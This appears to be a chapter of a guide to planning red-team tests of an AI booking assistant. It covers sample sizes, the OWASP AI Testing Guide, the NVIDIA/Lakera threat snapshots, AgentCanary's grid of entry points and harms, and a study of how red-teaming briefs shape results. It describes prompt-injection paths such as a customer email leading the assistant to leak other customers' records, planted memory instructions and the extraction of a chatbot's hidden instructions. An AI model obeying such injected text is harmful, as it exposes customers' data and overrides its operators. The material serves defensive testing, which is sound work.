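
Accidents are harder to test for because the rates that matter are lower. The estimated chance that the assistant corrupts bookings in one bulk change was 0.1% to 2%. Ruling out a rate of 2% takes 149 error-free tries on a copy of the database, and showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000. Most tests could therefore only distinguish a careless assistant from a fairly careful one.

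Testing the parts of an attack separately can take fewer tries than testing the whole attack. Suppose an email gets Claude to look up other customers' records 20% of the time, and when it does, Claude sends them out 20% of the time. The whole attack then works 4% of the time, so testers need 74 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With 14 tries on each part, or 28 in total, they have a 91% chance of seeing both parts work. To test the sending part alone, they start Claude from the point where it has already read the email and retrieved the records. This starting point has to match what a real attack produces, so they should also complete the whole attack at least once, if they can, to check.

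### How published schemes connect threats to tests

The most general of these schemes is the AI Testing Guide. OWASP (2025) released version 1 on 26 November and describes it as the first open, community-driven standard for testing the trustworthiness of AI systems. The guide's repository has chapters on threat modelling followed by 32 named test cases, of which 14 cover the application layer, seven the model layer, six the infrastructure layer and five the data layer.

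At least five of these are relevant to the theft of customer records: indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, limits on an agent's behaviour, misuse of capabilities and data exfiltration while the system runs. A tester could use the names to check that a card covers every step. But testing each one separately could leave the whole path untested, as with a long STRIDE list. The tester also has to supply the system's details, such as the specific customer, database and messages.

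In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera design their tests for one system, NVIDIA's research assistant. The assistant searches documents and the web and writes a report in a fixed sequence of stages. The researchers describe each threat in a structured record called a *threat snapshot*, which gives the point where the attack enters, the points where the testers observe its effect, the attacker's objective, the measure of success and the expected output. Adding the text of an attack makes the snapshot ready to run.

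They chose threats by considering the assistant's intended use, what it can do, where attacks could enter and the worst possible outcome. They left out threats to functions the assistant lacks. For example, its tools can only search and read, so no scenario has an attacker misusing a tool to change something. An inventory supports this pruning well if it describes what the tools can really do, such as the booking assistant's shell reaching the database.

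The study had 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each, or 462 distinct tests. The researchers ran each test five times, for 2,310 runs in total, and scored each run at three stages of the assistant's work. The number of runs reflects the amount of testing, so the 22 scenarios are a better guide to how many threats the study covered.

In three of the 22 scenarios, no attack succeeded in 105 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, the average success rate across the 21 attacks in such a scenario is probably below 3%. But each attack had only five runs, so any one of them could still work up to 45% of the time. The scoring is also uncertain because a language model judged many of the results. On a sample of 99 outputs, its score matched a person's exactly 77% of the time and was lower 14% of the time, so it may have missed some successes.

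Ghosh and colleagues inserted attacks directly into the text that the search tools returned. If they had planted a document instead, they couldn't have told whether a failed attack meant that the model resisted it or that the search missed the document. Like splitting an attack into parts, this saved effort, and it showed where attacks weakened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average risk score for attacks hidden in search results fell from 0.38 at the first stage to 0.17 in the finished report, while the score for harmful requests from the user rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44.

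For such systems, OWASP instead recommends putting the document through the real process first and confirming that the search finds it. This shows whether an outsider could get the text to the model, while inserting the text directly is still useful for seeing what the model would do with it. The booking assistant reads all of its support email, so there is little need to test whether an outsider's text would reach it.

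*AgentCanary* organises tests by coverage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, built a grid of five ways that trouble can enter an AI agent and seven harms that can result, and tied each test to one entry point and one harm. Not every one of the 35 combinations is equally likely or feasible, but an empty cell is easy to see. The following grid adapts the idea to the booking assistant. The harms are three that the developer might name, and the plan is invented:

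| How the trouble enters | Stolen records | Wrong bookings | Stopped platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from a stranger on Telegram | Short check | Short check | Short check |
| A customer's email or a web page | Full card | Full card | Full card |
| The email plugin | One hour reading its code | Same hour | Same hour |
| A planted entry in memory | No test | No test | No test |
| The assistant's own mistakes | Questions from customers with similar names | Bulk changes on a copy | No test |

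The empty memory row deserves attention. Li and colleagues treat memory as a harm when an attack plants something there, and as an entry point when the planted text is already there and the test looks at what it causes. The testers could cover each case with a short card. One would check whether an email can get the assistant to save an instruction, and the other would start with the instruction in memory and check whether the assistant later obeys it.

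Li and colleagues tested twelve models and three agent frameworks, including OpenClaw. They found that agents that acted safely often hadn't recognised the attack. A card that records only whether data escaped would miss this, and the assistant might do worse against a slightly different email. They also score whether the agent completed the user's task, because an assistant that refused to answer any email would leak nothing but be useless.

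### How the instructions shape what testers find

Testers also need a brief, and its wording affects their results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. It identified thirteen ways in which the instructions or the surrounding exercise varied, including length, how specific the target was, whether there were examples and whether the text defined harm. Some exercises asked people to find any bad behaviour, while others named one kind of risk and divided it into subcategories.

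The next step was a simulation using five real sets of instructions, each rewritten for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The resulting 45 versions were given to the same language model, which acted as the attacker. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that category, the middle one narrowed it to loss of life, and the most detailed one added instructions for making a particular poison. The attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five models, 22,500 in total.

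Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions were very detailed or barely detailed than when they were in between, and more often when they were short or long than when they were medium-length. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when a frontier model played both attacker and target.

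The results for kind of harm and level of detail are firmer because the researchers varied these deliberately. Length, examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other features of those texts could explain the differences. The attacker was a language model, and people may respond to instructions differently. The attacks tried to elicit harmful content, whereas a penetration tester wants to reach a database. A higher success rate also doesn't mean that the attacks uncovered more kinds of problem.

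With those reservations, the result about detail supports giving testers both very specific test cards and an exploratory brief, which can be very broad, such as "find any way for an outsider to hurt this business through the assistant". Instructions between these extremes, like "test for data leakage", are the ones to avoid, because they narrow the search without telling the tester where to start. Feffer and colleagues also want the instructions for each exercise to be published, because readers can't interpret the results without them. For a penetration test, this means attaching the cards and the exploratory brief to the report.

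### Planned and exploratory time

Testers could spend all ten days on the cards in the grid. One reason to do so is that planned tests produce evidence about every entry, including evidence that an attack didn't work, which exploration rarely does. Testers who follow their interests may also return to the kinds of flaw they already know.

NVISO's post describes a team that launched a chatbot that was supposed never to reveal its internal instructions. The team had tested this rule against known attacks, but two days after launch a user got the instructions out with a variation that the automated tests didn't include. The post doesn't identify the team, and one anecdote can't show how common this is. The team had listed the right risk and tested it, but the tests missed the attack because they contained only wordings that somebody had already collected. Listing more risks would not have helped,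 but having someone spend a few hours trying their own ways to break the rule might have.

The list should therefore set the order of work, but testers may also explore risks that aren't on it. The contract limits what they may touch, so exploring doesn't entitle them to attack Anthropic's servers or read real customers' bookings.

Little evidence supports any particular division of time. Six days of cards and two of exploration would be a reasonable start for the booking assistant, and the testers can adjust it. If they explore for half a day early on and find a serious weakness that no card covers, the list is probably poor and exploration deserves more time. If two such sessions find nothing new, the remaining hours can go to extra tries on the most damaging risks. Leaving all the exploration to the last day would leave no time to follow up what it finds.

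A tester who gets a strange reply while exploring should save the email, the model version and the log, then repeat the attempt. If the attempt succeeds again, the tester can write a card for a colleague to run. OWASP wants findings to include the steps to reproduce them and how often the attempt succeeded.

### Correcting the inventory and the ranking

Results from the first few days often change what the testers should do with the rest. The following examples are invented:

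| Finding | Correction |
|---|---|
| The database account can change records, though the developer said it could only read them | Correct the inventory and restore every risk that "read-only" had ruled out |
| A stranger's Telegram message gets a reply | Correct the list of people who can instruct the assistant, and replace the short check with a full card |
| The assistant's query returns payment details that nobody had listed | Add them to the inventory and ask the developer to rate the impact of a leak again |
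| The email attack works in 12 of 20 tries | Raise its likelihood |

The last correction is for repeated attempts. If each email has a 60% chance of success, a customer who sends five has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of a successful attack during the year is then close to the chance that somebody tries, which raises the estimate from 2–40% to 10–50%.

Failed test attacks lower a risk's ranking less than people expect. After 59 attempts with no successes, the true success rate could still be almost 5%, which may be enough for a customer to succeed by sending many emails. The risk falls further if something limits the attempts, such as an alert after the third suspicious email. The tester should check that the alert works before relying on it.

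When exploration turns up a serious weakness that wasn't near the top of the list, the testers should find out why. If the inventory lacked the component, they should look for other things the same person forgot to mention. If the component was there but nobody thought of the threat, they should improve the method for finding threats, perhaps by adding another catalogue or a reviewer from a different background. If the risk was on the list with a low rating, they should recheck other ratings that rest on the same assumption.

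Risks that nobody tested also need an entry in the report. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings and wants testers to report them. For the booking assistant, the testers would record that they did not examine planted memory entries, and why.

Test results also go out of date. OWASP advises running tests regularly, and at least before deployment. To measure a fix, Ghosh and colleagues told the research assistant's final stage not to include links or text unrelated to the topic, then reran four scenarios that had often succeeded. The average risk score fell by about half, but in each scenario at least one attack still worked completely. If the booking platform's developer adds an email allow-list, or Anthropic replaces the model, the testers can rerun the card for stolen records and compare the two counts. They should use new wordings as well as the old ones, because a fix may block only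 the emails that the developer has already seen.
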